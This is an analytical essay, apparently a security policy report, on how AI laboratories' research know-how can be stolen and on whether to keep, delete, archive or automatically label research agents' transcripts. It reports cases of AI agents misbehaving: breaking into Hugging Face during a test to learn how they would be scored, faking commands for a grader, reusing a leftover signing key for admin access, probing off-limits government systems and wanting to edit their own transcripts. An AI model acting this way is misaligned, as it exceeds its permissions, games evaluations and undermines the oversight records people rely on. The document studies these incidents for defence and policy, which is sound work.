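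Keeping most of a company's code in one repository lets a thief copy more of it with a single stolen account. Plumb explains that GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's repository, grants read access to a whole repository at a time. A company can require a colleague's approval before anyone changes the code, but this doesn't stop a thief who only wants to copy it.

A spy who had recruited the same employee and relied on her memory would have learned about the projects she had worked on, but access to her account could also have shown him projects she had never heard of. OpenAI says that its most sensitive work is elsewhere, and since Hacktron didn't look, outsiders can't tell how much a thief would have found.

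In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells cybersecurity to the American government, got into Anthropic's systems through business software from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days and failed, then its AI agents succeeded in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and had not reached source code or model weights.

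NDTV reports Cathedral's claim that it could read Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Accounts differ on which conversations with Claude stayed out of reach. TechRadar reports that Cathedral apparently did not get employees' conversations, while Infobae reports an assurance about customers' conversations. Only employees' conversations would be research records, so the difference matters to a laboratory worried about its know-how.

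Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Infobae notes that a frightening report is good advertising for a security company like Cathedral, and that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

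In 2023, an outsider took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model from the company's internal messages. OpenAI said he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, employees had discussed details of GPT-4 where every colleague could read them. According to NDTV's sources, OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, although it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

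None of these intruders is known to have taken research agents' transcripts in bulk. The cases show that outsiders can reach the kinds of systems where a laboratory keeps its code and conversations. Any estimate of how much a thief could take is an inference from how much those systems hold.

### What people say in a room

The criminal case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, gives some idea of what a spy might want from people rather than from records. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in September 2026. The allegations remain unproven. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government, or that the Saudi government was involved in the alleged plan.

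Prosecutors say executives discussed unpublished research, strategy and dealings with governments in the room. People use such meetings to decide which questions a laboratory should pursue, a subject agents write little about. If the allegations are true, even an engineer who worked at the company thought these discussions were worth recording.

A recorder captures little text, though. At 150 words a minute, six hours of talk a day over 20 working days is about 1.1 million words, or 6.5 megabytes. By the lower estimate given earlier, Anthropic's agents write about two terabytes a month, some 300,000 times as much. An hour of executives' talk may be far more valuable than an hour of an agent's output, but it can't contain forty exact settings for a training run.

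A court filing reported by NDTV alleges that Alfozan also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The search concerned people's movements, not research, so it is only indirect evidence about the theft of know-how. But such a tool could also find a training recipe if its user had access to the document containing it.

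Meetings are also turning into records. Alfozan allegedly used a hidden device to find out what people said in one room, while Cathedral's agents got meeting transcripts that already existed as text.

### The risk of getting caught

A spy who recruits employees has to reveal himself to them, and they may report him to their security department. Xu Yanjun's approach to a GE engineer led to his arrest. Stealing files avoids this risk.

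A spy who tries to recruit staff is more likely to be reported when the know-how is spread among many people. Suppose ten engineers each know part of a training recipe, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting a spy's approach. If the spy approaches all ten, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A thief who takes the recipe from a repository may need access to only one account.

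Planting devices in a building is risky too. Prosecutors believe Alfozan planted the recorder around 28 September, and OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September. Security staff found a similar device in his bag on 5 October. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly one-way to Riyadh.

Elicitation is much harder to detect. An engineer who explains a trick to a friendly stranger at a party may never realise she has leaked anything, so neither she nor her employer will investigate.

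Computer intrusions leave more evidence, but a company may find it too late. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By then Cathedral's agents had reached salaries and meeting transcripts. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its fault about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it. Both groups told their targets what they had done, so neither incident shows how often a laboratory would catch a thief who didn't. Su Bin's group had access at Boeing for three years before anyone noticed.

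### What it costs to hire or to break in

Alfozan's pay gives a rough idea of what it costs to recruit an AI engineer. CBS News reports that he earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in shares when he joined OpenAI in 2025. Assuming the shares vest over four years, his package came to about $935,000 a year. A rival would have to offer at least that much, although it would also get his work.

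A spy may not have to match an employee's salary, whereas recruiting even someone who is willing to leave can be expensive or slow. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan on WhatsApp to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his shares vested.

Infobae reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI to get into OpenAI, which paid it a $6,500 reward. The $3,000 excludes the time of three skilled researchers. Even so, their effort fits within the limits of the second-weakest of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five attacker classes, which is one professional working for several weeks with $10,000. The experts who rated those classes in 2025 could not have known how much the newest models would help people with such small budgets.

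By the earlier estimate, a thief would pay about $344,000 to read 100 gigabytes of stolen text, on top of the cost of breaking in, and adapting what they find could cost far more. Someone who recruited an engineer instead would still have to pay for experiments, but the engineer could tell them which to skip.

### What the courts allow

American courts treat an engineer's memory differently from her files. *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a page by the trade-secrets law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the rules in California, where the leading American laboratories are based. The state voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In a 2020 case that Apple won, a California appeals court held that an employer can't sue a former employee merely for using her own knowledge in a new job, because such a lawsuit would in effect ban her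 from working for a competitor.

A laboratory may have trouble proving that a rival's recruit revealed its secrets. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI over a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. By the end, its case depended on a single allegation, that Li had told OpenAI's recruiters in a presentation about the methods xAI used to improve its Grok 4 model after pretraining.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend them again. Li had allegedly shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's staff could have taken the word to refer to his promise to keep the recruitment process private. The judge also held that even if Li had revealed secrets, OpenAI would not have broken the law merely by listening, because passively receiving a trade secret doesn't count as acquiring it. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI did more than listen. The ruling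 did not clear Li, and Beck Reed Riden notes that a candidate who volunteers secrets can still get into trouble.

OpenAI then asked xAI to pay just over $1 million of its legal costs. xAI had requested a six-month pause to look for evidence, but the court refused because a company should investigate before it sues. Investigating first is hard when the alleged theft took place in conversation.

Copied files give a victim more evidence to show a judge. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and several others, alleging that a former engineer, Chang Liu, had used an Apple laptop he never returned to reach Apple's network after he left, and had downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple has not proved this, but Beck Reed Riden argues that its complaint describes the active conduct that xAI's complaint lacked.

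A law-abiding competitor can therefore learn a good deal by hiring a laboratory's staff, but it won't steal records. If more of the laboratory's know-how is in records rather than in its engineers' heads, that competitor will learn less from each person it hires, so automated research might even make the laboratory safer against such rivals.

Foreign intelligence services are different because they already break other countries' laws. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the firm, told The New York Times that an American court would find it very hard to do anything about distillation abroad. A court would have the same difficulty with a foreign state that holds a copy of a laboratory's files. Most of the extra danger from records comes from thieves like these, who can also best afford to use them.

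### Someone who can answer questions

Hiring someone from a leading laboratory provides the kind of personal contact that Collins's laser builders needed. The recruit can explain why her team dropped an idea, recognise a healthy loss curve and say which of two confusing results she would trust.

A recruited researcher's factual knowledge goes out of date as fast as a stolen file, but she will learn her new employer's methods and keep improving them. A spy who stays at the laboratory can also report on new work, as long as she isn't caught. A thief with continuing access to the servers can follow new work without an insider's help.

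A researcher can't remember everything, and stored sessions preserve many wrong turns that she will have forgotten. She also may not know what agents found on projects she wasn't supervising. As laboratories automate more of their work, fewer people may know these findings.

Stolen records and a recruit would be most useful together. A former employee could explain that "cluster B" is a set of chips and that the team stopped trusting a certain benchmark in the spring. In the earlier model, a thief who is 18 months behind and spends $1 billion a year on computing gains three months and about $0.2 billion if he can use half of the stolen records. If a recruit helped him use three quarters, he would gain 7.5 months and about $0.9 billion. The shares of one half and three quarters are invented, but the extra $0.7 billion is hundreds of times what one engineer earns in a year, so a thief who has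 a laboratory's records also has a strong reason to hire its staff.

### Short secrets and long recipes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that large insights are harder to steal than small ones. If so, records should add little to the risk of theft for short secrets, because those leak in conversation anyway. They should add a great deal for long recipes, because nobody could recite them.

| Kind of know-how | Rough size | In conversation | From one recruited engineer | From copied files |
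| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A formula like the attention mechanism | A few hundred characters | Leaks in minutes | Easily | Exactly, if the thief finds it |
| Forty settings for a training run | About a page | Unlikely to come out complete | Mostly right, if she worked on it | Exactly |
| A training pipeline of 30,000 lines | 1.2 megabytes | About 22 hours to read aloud | The parts she wrote, roughly | Exactly |
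| A year of failed experiments | Gigabytes or more | A few memorable ones | Those she was involved in | Nearly all, if the laboratory kept them |

The evidence fits this distinction fairly well for long recipes. An engineer who recalls forty settings from memory will probably get at least one wrong. A rival who hires her can have her run tests to find her mistakes, but with the stolen files he could skip those tests.

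But a recipe's size never stopped someone with access to the files from stealing it. Ding did not have to memorise the thousands of pages he took. Size did make stolen material hard to search and understand, but machine reading removes much of that difficulty.

Even if a laboratory did all its research by hand, its code would still be in a repository, and a model could explain that code to a thief. Part of the lost protection therefore comes from machine reading, which helps a thief with any company's files. Automated research adds records that staff would not have written down, such as failed experiments and the wrong guesses that led to a setting. These records make little difference to a thief who only wants to run a recipe whose code was always in the repository, but they could save months for one who has to adapt it to different chips and data.

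Stealing records also helps with short secrets, because a spy who hears one in conversation doesn't know whether it works. Suppose a spy hears ten promising ideas at parties, and two of them improve a model. He has to test all ten, and a small test might mislead him. The laboratory's logs would show which two worked, on what size of model and by how much. They would also contain ideas that no employee had mentioned.

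Some short secrets may exist only in the records. If an agent discovers a better formula and nobody has read its summary yet, no employee can give the formula away, and a thief can get it only by taking the files or discovering it himself. Such secrets are probably still uncommon, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to their research mainly as an assistant. They would become more common if agents produced results faster than their supervisors could read them.

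## Keeping or deleting the records of research agents

Deleting an agent's records prevents them from being stolen later, but the company also loses the use of them. Companies use these records to find out when an agent has misbehaved, repeat experiments, satisfy auditors and train better agents. Complete records that go back a long way are the most useful, both to thieves and for all of these purposes.

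### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. METR and Redwood Research, an American non-profit that works on AI safety, then sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

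The investigators concluded from the agents' records that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them rather than to steal its answers. Hugging Face's own logs recorded what the intruders did, but the investigators needed the agents' reasoning to find out why.

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked in small trials, because they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new copy of the server where the agents had been leaving messages. METR writes that the switch erased the old messages, but OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage. OpenAI's report quotes a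 message from 12 May, so at least some of the old messages seem to have survived, though METR did not have them.

The investigation also suggests what outsiders can learn from such records. The team had OpenAI's models do most of the reading and used about $400,000 of computation. By the last visit, the team could process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to read the 100 gigabytes of text in the earlier example in about an hour. But its analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the messages were hard to interpret out of context. A thief would also lack the help of the nine OpenAI researchers who answered the team's questions.

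OpenAI treated the agents' reasoning as a trade secret. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of it word for word, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained the main model involved.

Keeping records leads to demands to publish them. Texas congressman Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI that it had not released the logs he asked for, and that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute. He also objected that the investigators could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. But if OpenAI released the raw logs, any rival could read them without stealing anything.

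### Learning about an incident months later

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. An internal team had noticed the agents' message board a month earlier. Keeping the records did not help much while nobody acted on them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why a leading laboratory wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs.

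OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring of its agents' chains of thought. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring is probably the best argument for keeping records only briefly, because a laboratory that reads every transcript as the agent writes it could save the suspicious ones and soon delete the rest.

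However, a monitor mostly finds what someone has told it to look for. After the incident, OpenAI knew what kind of behaviour to search for and went back over millions of past training and test runs. In one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems and shared data with one another without permission. OpenAI could discover this only because it had kept the records.

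A 30-day limit on keeping records would have left enough to reconstruct the attack, but not how it developed. On 20 July, OpenAI would have had records only from 20 June onward, so it would have deleted the evidence for the first fourteen entries in its timeline, which run from 20 April to 17 June. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Most of the relevant training records would be older than the incident.

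The Australian cases took longer to discover. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Also in June, OpenAI's agents obtained historical, non-public bushfire data through a New South Wales government website. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

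That is at least 91 days after the access, so even a strict 90-day limit would have erased the record. A sensible company would have stopped deleting records on 20 July, when it realised what its agents had done. With a 30-day limit, it would still have had the records from 20 June onwards, but not those from 1 to 19 June.

OpenAI found the New South Wales access while reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Kitson (2026) in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, not all of which necessarily suffered a break-in, and expects the work to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

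If the 50 petabytes were all plain text, reading them once at $2 per million tokens would cost about $25 billion. Spending $500,000 a day for six months comes to only $90 million, so OpenAI must be filtering most of the data by cheaper means, or much of it isn't text.

So much data also slows down the search, and the Guardian attributed the late discovery in New South Wales to the volume. A thief would have to choose what to take, because copying 50 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 15 months.

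Outsiders may also still hold evidence of what agents did after a laboratory has deleted its own copy. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki that anyone can change. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. A company needs its own records to check a claim that such agents were its own.

### What deletion protects and what it destroys

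The principle behind deletion is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose needs. The European Union's data protection law requires this for personal data and bars companies from keeping such data longer than they need it. The same reasoning applies to research records, because a laboratory has to guard every file it keeps.

Old data has made some well-known breaches much worse. After hackers broke into the American phone company T-Mobile in 2021, the company's first count of those affected included about 7.8 million current customers with monthly contracts and just over 40 million former or prospective customers who had applied for credit. In 2023, the Australian lender Latitude lost about 6.1 million records dating back to at least 2005, about 94% of which customers had supplied before 2013.

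Old research records are less dangerous, file for file, than old customer records, because a training recipe becomes outdated within a few years, while a person's date of birth never changes. Passwords and keys are an exception, because they keep working until someone changes them. On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left on a shared server, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents' transcripts can contain credentials too.

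Some deleted records can't be recreated. A laboratory can repeat a training experiment if it still has the code, data and settings. But it can't expect a rerun agent to produce the same transcript, because the model's output is partly random and the laboratory may have retired that version of the model. Without records of failed attempts, later agents may also repeat them, and failed attempts can account for most of the cost of agents' research.

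Missing data also makes it hard to show that nothing bad happened. The security company Asymmetric Security used only public data to study the OpenAI agents' activity on Australian and United Nations websites. Information Age reports that the agents had used disposable accounts that expired after 48 hours, so some of the data was gone. The investigators concluded that nobody could be certain that the agents had not accessed anything sensitive.

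### Comparing 30 days with two years

A small model gives a rough idea of how much know-how a time limit protects. Suppose that agents add about the same amount of know-how to the records each month, and that it loses half its value every *h* months. If the laboratory deletes records after *T* months, a thief who copies everything in a single break-in gets this share of the value of all the records it has ever made:

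Exposed share = 1 − 2^(−T/h)

The eight-month halving time for algorithms is a reasonable first guess for *h*, or about four months if progress is now twice as fast.

The laboratory can't delete its current code, settings and instructions, because staff and agents use them every day. In the last two columns of this table, those working files contain half of the valuable know-how (an invented figure), and only the other half depends on the time limit.

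| Know-how loses half its value in | 30 days, records only | Two years, records only | 30 days, with working files | Two years, with working files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 8% | 88% | 54% | 94% |
| 4 months | 16% | 98% | 58% | 99% |

The 30-day limit reduces the exposed share by a factor of six to ten if only the records are counted, but by less than half if the working files are counted too.

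The limit also protects less if agents write more every month, because then more of the know-how is recent. If their output doubled every four months, while know-how still lost half its value every eight months, 30 days of records would contain 23% of the value instead of 8%. The model also covers only a single theft. A thief who stayed in the system for a year, copying each month's records before the laboratory deleted them, would collect about two thirds of the value.

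Deleting transcripts after 30 days therefore does little against a thief who only wants to run the current recipe. It also does little against one who wants to train his own model on the transcripts, since a month of a large laboratory's output is likely more than he needs. It helps more against a thief who has to adapt the recipe to other chips and data, because the failed experiments he needs to learn from are mostly in older transcripts.

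### Five middle courses

The cheapest compromise is to delete most records after 30 or 90 days and keep anything that a monitor has flagged. The drawback is that the laboratory has only that long to notice a problem, including one with the records themselves. After a software change in November 2025, one of OpenAI's services stopped publishing some of the audit logs that business customers rely on. OpenAI found out in February 2026, when a customer reported it. A laboratory that deleted its original records after 30 days would not have been able to fill such a gap.

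A laboratory could instead keep a summary of each transcript and delete the original. This saves a lot of space, but the laboratory has to trust the summary. In METR's investigation, one of the OpenAI models doing the analysis described an agent's attempt to slip a malicious change into a private Hugging Face project, but did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. A second agent, which METR used to check the description, flagged that it might make the behaviour sound too serious. METR could settle the matter by going back to the transcript, which a laboratory with only summaries could not do.

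Summaries are also the part of the records that a thief can use most easily. A laboratory could reduce this risk by writing them for investigators and leaving out research details such as step sizes. Such a summary might list the systems an agent contacted, the permissions it used and any rules it broke. It would not help a thief much in repeating an experiment or training better agents.

A third approach is to encrypt old records and divide the key among several people. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The laboratory picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

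y = 7 + 4x

The first person gets the point at x = 1, where y is 11. The second gets x = 2 and y = 15, and the third gets x = 3 and y = 19. Any two points fix the line, so two people can follow it back to x = 0 and read off the 7. One point alone fits a line through any key at all. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share gives no clue.)

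If three of five people must combine their shares of the key to open the archive, a thief with an independent 10% chance of getting each share has a 0.9% chance of getting enough. If each person has an independent 10% chance of losing a share, the laboratory also has a 0.9% chance of being unable to open its own archive. The thief's chance is higher if one administrator's account gives access to several shares. The key doesn't protect the records while the archive is open, and a review like OpenAI's keeps it open for months. Destroying enough shares, though, makes every copy of the records unreadable at once, including any that a thief has already taken in encrypted form.

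Offline archives are disks or tapes with no network connection, so a thief has to reach them physically. A current tape cartridge (LTO-9) holds 18 terabytes, so 50 petabytes would fill about 2,800 of them. At $100 each, the tapes would cost $280,000, about as much as half a day of OpenAI's review. But reading one takes about 12.5 hours, so reading them all with 50 tape drives would take 29 days.

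An offline copy also protects the records from the agents. METR found that many agents wanted to edit or delete their own transcripts. It saw no sign that any had succeeded, but could not rule it out. But an offline archive is slow to open, so it is of little use for training new agents or checking what happened an hour ago, and the laboratory would still need to keep recent records online.

The last option is to keep the records on a server that answers questions about them but doesn't let anyone copy the files. OpenAI already has an internal tool that works partly like this. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data and follows its permissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes* reports that the data came to 600 petabytes in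 70,000 datasets. That is twelve times as much as OpenAI is now reviewing. METR's visit was a more tightly controlled version, since the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and the company decided which passages they could publish.

Such a server would stop a thief from taking records in bulk, so he couldn't train a model on them or search them again later with a better model. But even if an account could receive only 20 kilobytes of answers a day, he could get Dean's ten most useful kilobytes in one morning by asking the server to find them. The laboratory would also need to limit what each person can ask about, have someone review unusual questions and closely guard the administrators' accounts, which can usually copy everything.

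A laboratory could combine these methods by keeping 30 days of records online for its agents and monitors and moving older ones to an encrypted offline archive that any three of five people can open together. It could still have investigated the New South Wales access, after a delay of some weeks. A thief who broke in once would get only the most recent month of records and the working files.

### What the law requires

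No law discussed here requires a laboratory to keep every transcript its research agents write. The duties these laws impose mostly concern documents about a model or an incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep descriptions of their most capable models, including how they tested them, for at least ten years after each model goes on the market, and to keep the data they gather on a serious incident for at least five years. A laboratory could still delete the transcripts behind those descriptions. The duties also mainly concern models that reach the European market, so the Code may not fully cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

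California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside companies. Large developers must send summaries to the state of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they black out parts of the safety documents they publish, they must keep the full versions for five years. The law sets no retention period for agents' logs.

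New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep it until five years after a model went out of use. Lawmakers later rewrote the act along the lines of SB 53.

The main question about any other state measure, including Illinois's SB 315, is whether it requires a report or the evidence behind it. A company can report an incident from a short summary, but an auditor needs the transcripts to decide whether that summary is true.

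Lawsuits can create a much broader duty. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must preserve relevant material and suspend any normal deletion that would destroy it. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. A court can penalise a company that lets evidence disappear, and if the company meant to deprive the other side of it, the court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable.

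On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen attorneys general from other states asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material and warned of such penalties. These include everything "relating in any way" to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack, and current and past tests of the same kind. Read literally, the request covers much of the research behind that model, which may be some of the company's most valuable know-how.

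A hold can also last a long time and cover far more than the dispute needs. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including ones that users had deleted. The requirement to save new logs ended that September. The order covered customers' conversations, but a judge could make a similar one for research agents' records.

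A laboratory that is often in court may therefore never be able to delete its most sensitive records, whatever its policy says. But a legal hold only requires it to preserve them. The laboratory can usually move the records to an encrypted offline archive and delete the copies on its research servers, as long as it can still produce the records when a court asks.

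## Labelling secret material automatically and stopping it from leaving

A laboratory that wants to guard its secret records more closely than the rest has to know which ones they are. The usual tool is a sensitivity label, which shows how secret a file is and who may handle it. Many companies add data-loss prevention, software that inspects files and messages and blocks or reports those that should not leave. Both work badly if files are mislabelled.

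People can't label files as fast as agents write them. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At one minute per transcript, labelling them would take 21,000 to 42,000 people working full time. Those people would also be reading the laboratory's secrets, so spies would have reason to recruit any of them.

The American government has the same trouble with its classified files. In the *2021 Annual Report to The President* (2022) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classified information, the director wrote of a "tsunami of digitally created classified records". ISOO had also stopped collecting agencies' counts of new documents classified for reusing classified material, because it did not trust the figures. Many agencies had asked employees to count for a week and then scaled the result up to a year.

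### Training a classifier on past decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories after learning from examples. The best-documented one for government secrets belongs to the US State Department, which must review old diplomatic cables (reports between Washington and its embassies) before they become public after 25 years. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, describe how they used it on the cables from 1998:

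1. They trained the model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997.
2. The model gave each new cable a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for cables that resembled those reviewers had kept secret.
3. It cleared cables with very low scores, kept back those with very high scores and left the rest to people. At this stage it was confident about 61% of the cables.
4. Reviewers checked a sample of its decisions, and the team retrained it on their corrections. It was then confident about 92%.
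5. Reviewers checked a second sample, along with every cable that the model wanted to keep secret or was unsure about.

The process saved more than 80% of the reviewers' time. In the second check, reviewers agreed with the model on 99.5% of the 2,037 cleared cables they looked at, but on only 58.1% of the 405 it had marked to stay secret. The team blamed the low figure on reviewers who had misread the guidance, and it corrected them.

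The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks because only about 2% of the cables stayed secret in the end, so a program that cleared everything would have been right 98% of the time. Out of 100,000 cables, the model would clear about 80,000 that nobody read, and reviewers would keep about 2,000 of the rest secret. If 0.5% of the cables the model cleared should have stayed secret, it wrongly cleared 400, or one secret in six. That estimate is based on about ten cables, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of them.

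An earlier pilot on 78,000 cables from 1997 reached about 96% agreement with reviewers, according to Government Executive (2023). By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) emphasised that people would always stay involved, partly to notice when the cables' topics drift from those in the training examples.

Drift would be a much bigger problem for an AI laboratory. The State Department had years of past decisions about a stable kind of document, and the department's algorithm doesn't understand the information it sorts, according to the American Historical Association. A laboratory's most valuable secret may be a method nobody had thought of last month, so it may resemble nothing in the training examples. A file's subject is also a poor guide to its sensitivity. *Archives and AI* (2021) describes the argument that sensitivity depends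 heavily on the context in which people produce and use a document. For example, a loss curve from a published model is harmless, but one from an unreleased model may not be.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that agents write one million files a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are sensitive. A classifier that catches 95% of the sensitive files finds 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, it raises 9,990 false alarms:

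Share of alarms that are real = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

If each alarm took five minutes to check, checking them all would keep about 114 people busy every day. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless file in a thousand. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common sensitive files are, as this table shows for the same classifier.

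| Share of files that are sensitive | Found each day | Missed each day | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A research laboratory may be closer to the bottom row, because a transcript includes the text of every file the agent opened. Most alarms would then be correct, but 5,000 sensitive files a day would get the wrong label.

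False alarms do little harm if the classifier only assigns labels, because they make 1% of harmless files a little harder to open. They are much more disruptive if the classifier holds each flagged message until a person has reviewed it, since an agent may have to stop work and wait.

### How accurate classifiers are

The 95% and 1% in the example are better than some tests have found. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested language models on 4,502 sentences from the Clinton White House. American agencies may withhold text that shows officials' opinions and advice before a decision, and annotators had put 29% of the sentences in that category. Such text is a fair stand-in for a laboratory's discussions of what to try next.

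A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, found 46% of these sentences when Larooij and Graus simply asked it about each one. When they had it reason in steps and showed it examples of the kind it had got wrong, it found 80%, and 54% of its flags were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well with the simple question alone. Having several copies of the small model vote lowered the share found to 40%.

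These figures imply that the best version of the small model wrongly flagged about 27% of the harmless sentences. At that rate, the laboratory with a million files a day would get 272,000 false alarms along with 800 real finds. The comparison is harsh, because one sentence gives a model little context and an opinion is harder to recognise than a list of training settings. But a laboratory would have good reason to use a small model like this, since it can run on the laboratory's own machines and costs little per file.

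*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) had people check a language model that searched agents' posts for private disclosures. When the model was highly confident, 12% of its flags were wrong, and when it was moderately confident, 41% were. Of 361 posts it had not flagged, six contained real disclosures. That is only 1.7%, but in 900,000 unflagged files it would come to about 15,000. (It would be lower where secrets are rarer.)

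*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) concludes that most commercial models raise too many false alarms on safe files for routine screening. However, the test was meant to compare them with its author's own system, which came out best. Independent tests are scarce partly because researchers rarely see real secrets, especially those of AI laboratories. *SARA* (2024) notes that a series of earlier studies used the same 3,801 government documents.

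### Letting files inherit their labels

A laboratory can also label a file according to what went into it, without looking at what it contains. Security researchers call this information-flow control, or taint tracking. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) attaches labels to an agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and allows a call only if the labels satisfy the security policy. Suppose a laboratory uses the labels "public", "internal" and "highly restricted":

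1. An agent opens a published paper, which is public, so the agent's working material is still public.
2. It opens the March training recipe, which is highly restricted, and from then on everything the agent writes is highly restricted too.
3. It leaves a note for the next agent about a typing error in the data loader. The note inherits the strictest label, although it contains no secret.
4. It tries to post a question about the loader on a public forum. The system compares the agent's label with the forum's and blocks the post.

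Labelling text by its source catches disguised secrets that a classifier might miss, because rewording the recipe doesn't change where it came from. It also labels harmless text as secret, such as the note about the typing error. A language model mixes everything in its working text, so the system can't easily tell which inputs affected a particular sentence, and the safe course is to assume they all did.

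The next agent reads the note while fixing a program that draws charts, and the program becomes highly restricted as well. A small calculation shows how fast this can spread. Suppose 0.1% of files start out highly restricted, and agents write each new round of files from ten randomly chosen files of the previous round. A new file escapes the label only if all ten of its sources did, so after n rounds:

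Highly restricted share = 1 − 0.999^(10ⁿ)

| Round | Highly restricted files |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% |

With three sources for each file instead of ten, the share of files with the strictest label passes 99% in the eighth round. Real agents mostly reuse files from their own project, which slows the spread. But once nearly every file has the strictest label, it no longer shows which files to guard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

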